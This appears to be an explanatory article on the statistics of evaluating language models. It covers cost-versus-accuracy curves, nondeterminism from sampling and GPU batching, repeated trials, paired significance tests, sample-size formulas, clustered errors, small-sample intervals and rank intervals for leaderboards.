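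*Equal time* suits uses where someone is waiting for the answer. Dan and colleagues gave each system 50 minutes per task and graded whatever it had produced by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks and failed 13 of those. If it had passed all 13 with more time, its score would have risen from 94.9% to 96.9%, level with GPT-6 Astra. The time a model takes also depends on how busy the vendor's servers are and on what the customer pays for. OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra in "Fast" and "Ultrafast" modes, so the same model could do better under a time limit on a more expensive plan.

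### Accuracy against cost

When the rules produce different rankings, a curve is more informative than a single score. The tester runs each model at several effort levels and plots accuracy against average cost per item, with one line per model. In the example, B's line is higher at every cost from 1 to 4 cents, and A reaches the highest accuracy only at 12 cents per item. At low or high effort, A is less accurate than B for the same money. A single ranking would be enough if one model's line were higher at every cost.

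ARC Prize published such a comparison in 2025. The models are now old, but the results show how poorly price predicted accuracy:

| System | Cost per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (low) | $200 | 75.7% |
| o3 (high) | $0.50 | 60.8% |
| o3-pro (high) | $4.16 | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $0.37 | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | $1.25 | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.04 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.57 | 33.0% |
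| Grok 3 Mini (low) | $0.01 | 16.5% |

OpenAI's o3-preview scored highest but cost 400 times as much as o3. o3-pro, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored slightly lower than cheaper models from the same company. A ranking by accuracy alone would put Gemini 2.5 Flash near the bottom, although it matched Gemini 2.5 Pro for about a fifteenth of the price.

Plotting accuracy against tokens rather than cost can give a misleading picture of value, because the price per token differs between models. In Zeng and colleagues' results, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger allowance scored 88.0% using 2,581 tokens per problem, and a version of Qwen3 4B that they had trained to reason more briefly scored 62.3% using 2,026. Each Gemini answer cost about 3 cents at the listed price of $12 per million output tokens, while the team's estimate for running Qwen works out at 0.02 cents. Gemini scored 26 points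 higher with about 27% more tokens, but it cost about 150 times as much per problem.

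## Why does a model answer the same question differently, and what do repeated trials reveal?

Even with the prompt, settings and scoring code fixed, a tester can send the seating puzzle twice and get two different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because chat models usually pick their words partly at random. Some also comes from how servers handle many customers' requests at once, which a customer can't control.

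### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software called the decoder uses the scores to pick one. The chosen token joins the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again.

The decoder first turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*:

```
probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]
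```

*T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the decoder favours the highest-scoring tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose these are a model's scores for the four names just before it fills in seat 1:

| Temperature | Dev | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
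| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The decoder then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 gives Dev, one between 0.637 and 0.839 gives Ana, and so on. The model would start with a wrong name 36% of the time, even though the right name, Dev, has the highest score. At temperature 0.5, this would happen 13% of the time.

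The random numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Some vendors let customers set the seed, but reusing a seed reproduces the text only if the probabilities are also exactly the same.

One different token can change everything after it, because the model generates each token based on the text so far. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Even if the decoder picked the top token 99.9% of the time, the chance of it doing so 1,000 times in a row would be only 37% (0.999^1000). Many of the different token choices change only the wording, and a model can correct a mistake before its final answer, so the text varies far more than the answers do.

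### Why temperature 0 is not enough

The formula doesn't work at temperature 0 because it would divide by zero, so software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time instead. With no random draw, the same request should always produce the same text, but on a shared server the output often varies.

The reason is rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision and round the result of each addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

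```
(1,000 + 4) + 4  →  1,000 + 4  →  1,000
1,000 + (4 + 4)  →  1,000 + 8  →  1,010
```

In the first line, the computer rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice, so both fours disappear. In the second, it rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a program added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

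A token's score depends on a huge number of such sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) split into parts and compute side by side. The order in which a GPU adds the numbers changes because a server processes several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the GPU may split the sums differently when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a model's answer to the seating puzzle can depend on how many other people are using the service. Another common explanation is that the parts finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that this is not the main cause, because it repeated the same large calculation 1,000 times on a GPU in one test and got identical results.

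The effect on a score is tiny and usually makes no difference. But if the two best tokens score 2.5000 and 2.4999, it can reverse their order, and the two texts diverge from there. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small open model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two texts for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but after it, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

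Thinking Machines sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a test that only checked the city would have recorded no change.

The differences can affect accuracy on reasoning tasks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the number and type of GPUs and the batch size, even though the model always chose the most likely token. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five commercially hosted models ten times on eight tasks, using settings that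 should have made the results repeatable. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. Both figures are maximums, so a typical tester would see less variation.

The remedy is *batch-invariant* serving, which makes the GPU add the numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate test by Thinking Machines, it increased the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 seconds to 42. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for repeatable output cut a server's total speed from 931 tokens per second to 415, because the whole batch had to use the slower method. They propose generating text with the faster method and rechecking it in blocks of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the server goes back to the last one that did. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

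Only the server's operator can make these changes. A tester who hosts an open model can turn on batch invariance if the software supports it, but a customer of a commercial API has to use what the vendor provides.

### Fourteen deployments and the same 70 prompts

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, measured how repeatable commercial models are for their customers. Each of 70 prompts contained public documents about blood glucose meters and one requirement. The model had to label the requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki tested 14 deployments (seven models, each through two routes) and sent each prompt five times a day on two consecutive days. The repeated requests were identical, character for character.

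Suzuki requested temperature 0 wherever possible, but eight deployments rejected the setting and the four from Google accepted but ignored it. Only the two deployments of Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, ran at temperature 0. Users of many current models can therefore no longer follow the common advice to set the temperature to 0. OpenAI's models accepted a seed, but their labels still changed.

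Ten of the 14 deployments changed the label on at least one prompt within a single day, and another two did so only between the two days. These are the first day's results through each maker's own API:

| Model | Prompts with a changed label (of 70) | Prompts with any change in the reply (of 70) | Chance that two trials differ in label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 | 52 | 0% |
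| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 31 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 70 | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 70 | 9.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 70 | 10.3% |

One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five trials on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled this requirement "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. It cited different studies in the same document for the two opposite labels.

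Suzuki didn't check which labels were correct, so the table doesn't rank the models by quality. A model that always gave the same wrong label would get a perfect score. A zero also doesn't prove that a model is stable, because a model that departs from its usual label 45% of the time would still give that label five times in a row in about 5% of cases.

The rates may also be higher than they would be on a puzzle with one clear answer. In 42 of the 48 label changes in the table, at least one of the replies was "Cannot determine", an option the seating puzzle doesn't have.

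When Suzuki repeated the test at the lowest reasoning setting on the eight deployments that allowed it, the number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's API, it went from 14 to 42. Some of that increase may come from replies that hit the output limit, which Suzuki counted as changed labels.

To isolate the effect of batching, Suzuki ran the open model Gemma 4 31B at temperature 0 on a single server. Eight senders submitted the 70 prompts at the same time, five times over, both with and without batch invariance. The order of the two settings varied, and everything else stayed the same.

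| Batch invariance | Prompts with any change in the reply | Prompts with a changed label | Time for all 350 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 | 66 minutes |
| Off | 58 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 56 minutes |

Batching alone changed most of the replies and a few of the labels. This result doesn't show how much of the commercial models' variation came from batching, since most of them were also sampling at random. Suzuki works for a company that sells a repeatable assessment system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced that system's results. However, the server test agrees with the earlier one by Thinking Machines.

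A repeatable answer is no more likely to be correct. When Suzuki moved the repeatable system to a different model of GPU, 30 of 650 labels changed with identical prompts. These were close calls in which the hardware's rounding determined the answer, and each machine would have kept producing the same label every time. A tester who wants to estimate accuracy learns more from several trials that can vary than from one answer that never changes.

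### From changed answers to changed scores

An average over many questions hides much of this variation, because lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel. How far a score moves from run to run depends on how the uncertain answers are distributed. Here are three invented models that all average 90% on 50 seating puzzles:

| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
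| A always solves 45 puzzles and never solves the other 5 | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| B always solves 40 and solves the other 10 half the time | 90% | 3.2 points | 81% |
| C solves every puzzle 90% of the time | 90% | 4.2 points | 66% |

All three models could score 45 out of 50 in a single run. Only repeated trials show that A's failures are predictable and that C's could happen on any puzzle.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by running 12 models up to 30 times on six tasks. On one task, 100 questions that require combining facts from several documents, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs. A tester who ran each model once would have missed o4-mini's lead roughly one time in eight, though the paper doesn't explain how it counts ties.

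Potamitis and colleagues also tested whether a lower temperature makes scores steadier, using three strategies for prompting the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. The scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. They conclude that random token sampling alone does not explain the variation. This may not apply to asking a model a single question, because these strategies call the model many times and some involve random choices of their own.

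Another part of the study breaks down the variation in individual question scores. For the comparison between models, the shares were:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks, models, questions and their combinations | 71.9% |
| Length of the reply | 0.8% |
| Shifts that affect a whole run | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 26.7% |

It would be easy to read the 0.6% as proof that repeating a test hardly matters. But that row covers only cases in which a model does better or worse across a whole run. Suppose a model's answers to two puzzles alternate like this:

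| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle 1 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Puzzle 2 | wrong | right | wrong | right |

Every run scores 50%, so the overall score doesn't shift between runs, yet both answers change every time. In the breakdown, changes like these fall in the unexplained quarter, along with anything else the statistical model missed, so that quarter doesn't measure them alone. Potatmitis and colleagues leave the variation within single problems to future work.

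Shifts that affect a whole run can also matter more than their small share suggests, because they don't cancel out over 100 questions the way independent changes in single answers largely do.

A model that judges the answers could cause such a shift. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one AI agent on the same 95 tool-using tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the results on different tasks varied independently, the standard deviation should be at most about 4.7 points at the agent's average score. The excess is too small to be conclusive with 23 runs, but the judge is an obvious possible cause, because in every run it wrote a new list of key points for each task and marked the agent's work against that list.

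A tester can separate the judge's variation from the model's by saving the replies and having the judge mark them several times. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the judging ten times. Individual verdicts changed, but no model went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it. Two models in the middle of the ranking swapped places in four of the ten repeats.

### Do single runs put models in the wrong order?

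Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems. They ran the test three times in each of four settings (English or Spanish, with or without a request for step-by-step reasoning). In 10 of 12 cases (apparently the three runs in each of the four settings), at least one pair of models ranked in a different order in a single run than in the three runs combined.

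The paper concludes that rankings from a single run are brittle. But like Brittlebench, which altered the questions, the study counts a ranking as changed if any two models swap places. With eight models, an independent 6% chance of a swap in each pair would be enough to change the ranking about 10 times in 12.

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues don't report how many of the swapped pairs were nearly tied, but the models' overall scores suggest that at least some were. Accuracy varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so Grok-4 (79.7%) and o3-mini (77.5%) could easily swap ranks. Claude Opus 4, at 63.8%, was too far behind for that variation to put it first.

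This also explains how single runs could change the order so often without changing any verdict about statistical significance. The study checked those verdicts only for comparisons with Grok-4, and most of the other models were far behind it. It could therefore have missed changes in the verdicts on closer pairs lower in the order. The paper is also inconsistent about the closest comparison, describing o3-mini as statistically indistinguishable from Grok-4 in one place but counting all seven differences from Grok-4 as significant in another.

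The combined result of three runs is a questionable standard for judging one of those same runs. If two models are equally good, one run would rank them differently from a separate set of three runs about half the time, but differently from a three-run average that includes it only about 30% of the time. This overlap makes single runs look more stable than they are. It also inflates the paper's finding that two runs remove about 83% of the inversions, because both runs count towards the standard. Using all three runs removes the inversions by definition, because their combined result is the standard.

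The standard may also have created some inversions. The paper describes it in places as a majority vote, in which a problem presumably counts as solved if at least two of the three answers are right. For example, suppose model A has a 60% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves the same 62% of the problems and never the rest. B is more accurate, but a majority vote would rank A first, because A gets at least two of three answers right on 64.8% of the problems on average. Single runs would usually favour B, and the study would count those correct results as inversions.

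A fairer test would compare each run with the average of many other runs. Even so, the study shows differences in consistency that a single run could not reveal. Grok-4 changed its answer on about 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% for models in the GPT-4 family.

### What repetition cannot reveal

More trials give a better estimate of how a model does on these questions, with this prompt and this scoring code, but a fault in any of them can affect every trial. If the answer key to the seating puzzle wrongly put Ana in seat 1, a model that always solved the puzzle would score zero in every run, and the perfect agreement between runs would make the score look reliable. Similarly, when a parser rejects code fences and Gemini puts them around nearly every reply, extra runs mostly produce more rejected replies.

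Potatmitis and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Nano repeatedly with the simplest strategy, which just asks the question, and got an average score of 10.6% with a confidence interval from 10% to 12%. After they clarified the prompts and improved the code that reads the answers, the score rose to 31.3%. The original interval was narrow because the runs agreed with one another, but it was about 20 points below the corrected score. Across all ten strategies, these corrections raised the average scores but didn't make the runs more consistent.

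Repetition also can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) calculates that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence intervals on one programming benchmark by at most 23%, because most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of problems.

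## When is a difference between two models more than chance?

Chance affects a score through both the items the tester happens to pick and the answers the model happens to give. How much each matters depends on what the tester wants to claim, so the same results can support one claim but not another.

### Accuracy on these items and on items like them

A model's benchmark accuracy covers only the items in the test, while its generalized accuracy covers all similar items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues show in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) that the two need different calculations, because luck in choosing the items affects only the estimate of generalized accuracy.

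Suppose two models answer the same 50 seating puzzles many times and never change an answer. Model A always solves 45 and model B always solves 43, so A's benchmark accuracy is certainly higher, by four percentage points. But if A alone solves four puzzles and B alone solves two, A's lead depends on only six puzzles. Six coin tosses often split at least as unevenly as 4–2, and another 50 puzzles could easily favour B. The results therefore don't show that the models differ in generalized accuracy. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, notes that this can happen with pairs of leading models on the science test GPQA Diamond.

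If a test has *n* items and *K* trials of each, the uncertainty in the two estimates is:

```
variance for generalized accuracy = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n
variance for benchmark accuracy   = (within-item variance / K) / n
```

Between-item variance measures how much a model's true success rate varies across items. Within-item variance measures how much its answers to the same item vary, averaged over the items. The *standard error* is the square root of the score's variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

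Take a model that is right 80% of the time, with a between-item variance of 0.12 and a within-item variance of 0.04:

| Design | Total trials | Standard error, generalized | Standard error, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 trial each | 200 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 items, 4 trials each | 800 | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 200 items, unlimited trials | – | 2.4 points | 0 |
| 800 items, 1 trial each | 800 | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |

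Repeating the 200 items cannot bring the generalized standard error below 2.4 points. Running the same 800 trials on 800 different items halves the standard error. A tester making a claim about a kind of task should therefore add items first, and repeat them when new items are too hard to write or when consistency itself is of interest.

The tester needs at least two trials per item to separate the two variances. If a model gets *c* of its *K* trials at an item right, c(K − c) / [K(K − 1)] estimates the within-item variance, and the formulas use the average over all items. A single run gives only the sum of the two variances, so the usual formula for one run, √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy of *p*, gives the generalized standard error. As NIST points out, using this error makes the interval for benchmark accuracy wider than necessary.

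Repeating a test helps more on some tasks than on others. In Anthropic's guide *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. Running each item twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. In the example above, the limit is only a quarter, because the model's answers vary less from trial to trial.

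Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. Suppose the model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chances of being right are spread evenly, as before. At temperature 0 it always picks its more likely answer, so it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. A single run is as uncertain as it was at the higher temperature, but repeating the run no longer reduces the uncertainty, because all the variance is now between items. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. If the chances are instead spread evenly from a third to 100%, accuracy rises from 67% to 75%.

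### Comparing two models item by item

When two models answer the same items, they share the luck of the draw. If the items happen to be easy, both scores go up and the gap between them hardly changes. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by comparing the models on each item separately. Suppose model A gets 170 of 200 items right and model B gets 160, with one trial per item:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
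|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 156 | 14 | 170 |
| A wrong | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The models get the same result on 182 items. A's five-point lead comes entirely from the other 18, of which A wins 14 and B wins four. An unpaired analysis ignores this and uses only the two totals. Dividing the lead by its standard error gives *z*, which has to exceed 1.96 for the difference to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

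```
unpaired: standard error = √(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) = 3.8 points,  z = 1.3
paired:   standard error = √((18/200 − 0.05²) / 200)            = 2.1 points,  z = 2.4
```

A's lead over B is inconclusive when the models' scores are analyzed separately but significant when their results are paired item by item. The separate 95% intervals, about 80–90% for A and 74–86% for B, overlap by more than five points, but the paired interval for A's lead runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points. The paired calculation needs each model's result on each item, so no one else can do it if the tester publishes only totals.

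*McNemar's test* uses the 18 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any one of them, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that 18 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14–4 in either direction. This probability, called the *p-value*, is 0.031, or about 3%. It is not the probability that the models are equally good, which would also depend on how plausible that was beforehand.

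The exact test's p-values tend to be slightly too high. A common variant, the *mid-p* test, counts only half the probability of the observed split, and gives 0.019 here. The choice of version occasionally determines whether a difference counts as significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two small open models that scored 0.46 points apart on a test of 10,042 items. The standard McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054. A tester should choose the version before seeing the results, and shouldn't read much into whether a p-value this close to 0.05 falls above or below it.

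With several trials per item, the tester can average each model's trials on an item and subtract one average from the other. Dividing the standard deviation of those 200 differences by √200 gives the standard error of the mean difference. Miller cautions against treating 800 trials as 800 independent results, since four answers to one item are related.

Repeating trials can also help much more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single score. Suppose each model's answers have a within-item variance of 0.04. This random variation accounts for 0.08 of the 0.0875 variance in the item-by-item differences, because most of the variation in difficulty has cancelled out. With four trials per item, the random part shrinks to 0.02, and the standard error of A's lead falls from 2.1 points to 1.2. Using 800 different items instead would lower it only slightly more, to 1.0. If each model always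 gave the same answer to a given item, repeats would add nothing.

### How many items are enough?

Before running a test, the tester can work out how many items it needs to detect a gap of a given size. With one trial per item, a significance level of 5% and *power* of 80% (an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists), the formula is:

```
items needed = 7.85 × (disagreement rate − gap²) / gap²
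```

The disagreement rate is the share of items that only one of the models gets right. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. At the 9% disagreement rate in the example, detecting a five-point gap takes about 275 items, a three-point gap about 777 and a one-point gap about 7,060. With 200 items, the test would detect a true five-point gap about two-thirds of the time.

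A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that two models are equal. A 50-item test would miss most five-point gaps. When such a test does find a significant difference, the measured gap is usually larger than the true one, because only an unusually large gap could have reached significance.

The number of items needed to establish a difference depends heavily on how often the two models disagree, which a small pilot can estimate. Kotawala calculated how many items are needed to separate neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. The first and second were 1.2 points apart and needed about 1,700 items, because their results on individual questions were highly correlated (0.92). The fifth and sixth needed about 5,800, even though they were further apart (1.9 points), because their results had a correlation of only 0.45.

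Over 40 other comparisons between small open models, a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many items as an unpaired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis. It also allows for several trials per item:

```
items needed = 7.85 × (V + within-item variance of A / K + within-item variance of B / K) / gap²
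```

*V* is the variance across items of the difference between the models' true success rates. In one of Miller's examples, where a test has 198 items and answers vary a lot, running ten trials per item instead of one reduces the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Several general-purpose calculators assume unpaired data and give the sample size for one group. A user might try to correct that figure by multiplying it by one minus the correlation, but Kotawala shows that this gives about half the right number. For models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 515 items instead of 1,028.

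### Related items count for less

All these formulas treat each item as a separate draw, which is wrong when items share a template or a reading passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get every question about it wrong. Statisticians call such groups *clusters* and measure their effect with the *design effect*:

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here *m* is the number of items in each cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation between results on items in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

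Suppose the 200 items in the example were 50 families of four variants each, and the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.2 within families. The design effect would be 1.6, so the 200 items would carry only as much information as 125 independent items. The standard error of A's lead would rise from 2.1 points to 2.6, and *z* would fall to 1.9, just short of significance.

A *clustered standard error* allows for this using the results directly, so the tester doesn't have to estimate ρ. The tester takes the difference between the models on each item, subtracts the average difference, and adds the resulting figures within each family. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared family totals, divided by the number of items. If errors within a family tend to go the same way, the totals are large and so is the standard error.

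When Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models, the size of the increase varied by benchmark. On RACE-H, a set of reading questions, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how badly the usual intervals can fail. A small open model answered variants of school mathematics problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from the results. All the sets had the same size and mix of difficulty but drew on different numbers of templates:

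| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in all four designs, so their width gave no sign that those in the last row were wrong half the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent problems. These results are for a single model's scores, and a paired comparison may be less affected if both models do poorly on the same templates.

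Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. A related method, which resamples whole templates, produced intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, but only 53% of the time on programming tasks from two software projects. Qiu got much better results by estimating ρ from a separate pilot with more sources and widening the ordinary intervals to match. In the clustered mathematics designs, the widened intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time for pass@1, but the rate fell as low as 76% for pass@16.

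It isn't always obvious what counts as a cluster. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro were too small to detect with 80% power using the benchmark's 12,032 questions. Treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters raised that number to six. One of the two added pairs was 6.6 points apart, but the gap came mostly from a few subjects, so the number of questions needed to detect it rose from 432 to 13,621.

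The higher count is right for a claim about subjects in general, but the lower count is right for a claim about these 14 subjects in these proportions, since a new version of the exam would contain the same subjects. Qiu shows this on competition mathematics problems, where clustering by subject and difficulty seemed necessary when the mix of problems changed between draws, but ordinary intervals worked well once the mix was fixed.

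### Small tests need different intervals

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated thousands of test results for models with known true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items they contained it less often.

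The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points comes from those simulations, which cover accuracies from 0 to 100%. The problem is worst near the ends of that range, where many leading models now score. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 36% chance of getting all 50 items right. Its standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and excludes the true accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval* for a single model. For an accuracy of *p* on *n* items, with z = 1.96, it is:

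```
[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)
```

It pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, strongly for small tests and hardly at all for large ones:

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 170 of 200 | 80.1% to 89.9% | 79.4% to 89.3% |

They also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates based on the results. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's.

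For paired comparisons on small tests, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two models. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran more recent simulations comparing many methods on tests with fewer than 100 items. A simpler interval, by the statisticians Bonett and Price, did better than the Bayesian one in the worst cases and was much faster to compute. It adds one imaginary item to each type of disagreement, so in the example 14 and 4 become 15 and 5, and the total becomes 202. The resulting interval for A's lead is 0.7 to 9.2 points. Arawjo recommends using the mid-p version of McNemar's test alongside this interval.

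Both papers advise against using the *bootstrap* on small tests. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new sets of items from the existing ones and records how much the score changes. The new sets can't contain kinds of result that the original items lack, so a model with a perfect score gets 100% on every one. On paired right-or-wrong data, none of the bootstrap methods in Arawjo's simulations reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. However, Kotawala found a paired bootstrap about as reliable as McNemar's test with 500 items.

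Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. That minimum is partly a judgement call, but with so few items even a correct interval is usually too wide to rank models unless their performance differs greatly.

### Eighteen models make 153 pairs

At a 5% significance level, a test comparing two equally good models will find a false difference about one time in 20. If all 18 models in Humanity's First Exam were equally good, testing all 153 pairs would produce nearly eight false differences on average.

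The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With 153 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.00033 to count as significant. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and detects at least as many differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/153, the next with 0.05/152 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

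Holm's correction matters even with few comparisons. If a tester compares only the best model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, there are three pairs, and Holm's limits are 0.017 for the smallest p-value, 0.025 for the next and 0.05 for the largest. The p-value of 0.031 from the earlier example would pass only if it were the largest of the three and the other two had passed.

Correcting for more tests also requires more items. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons requires about 2.1 times as many items to keep 80% power as a test with no correction. By the same formula, 153 comparisons require about 2.5 times as many, so detecting a five-point gap in the example would take nearly 700 items instead of 275.

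When all the comparisons use the same items, their errors are related, so these corrections are stricter than they need to be. Arawjo found that the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates those relationships from the data, detected more real differences, and recommends it for tests with at least 30 items.

A tester can also make fewer comparisons. If the purpose of the test is to decide whether to replace one model with another, only that comparison matters, and it needs no correction however many other models appear in the table. The tester has to choose it before seeing the results, because picking the largest gap and testing only that one is the same as testing them all. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) shows how to report this. Its tables separate 28 comparisons that the researchers fixed in writing before the main test from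 12 exploratory ones, and give Holm-adjusted results both for the planned comparisons and for all 40.

Published rankings often place one model above another when their scores don't differ significantly. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction for comparing all 36 pairs.

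### Putting an interval around a rank

A table that lists a model as fourth implies more certainty than the scores may justify. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, describe a way to turn paired tests into a range of possible ranks. The tester compares a model with each of the others, corrects for the number of comparisons, and counts the clear wins and losses:

```
best possible rank  = 1 + number of models that are significantly better
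worst possible rank = number of models − number that are significantly worse
```

Suppose a table has five models, and one of them is significantly worse than one rival, significantly better than two, and not significantly different from the fourth. Its rank interval is 2 to 3, because either it or the fourth rival could be second.

The number of comparisons a correction must cover depends on the claim. To rank one model chosen in advance out of 18, the tester compares it with the other 17, so the correction covers those 17 comparisons. Claims about the whole table, or about whichever model came first, need a correction covering all 153 pairs. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls rank intervals for the first kind of claim marginal and those for the second simultaneous.

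The bootstrap, a shortcut in which the tester redraws the items many times and notes each model's range of ranks, is unreliable when models are tied. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks of tied models only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the method above.

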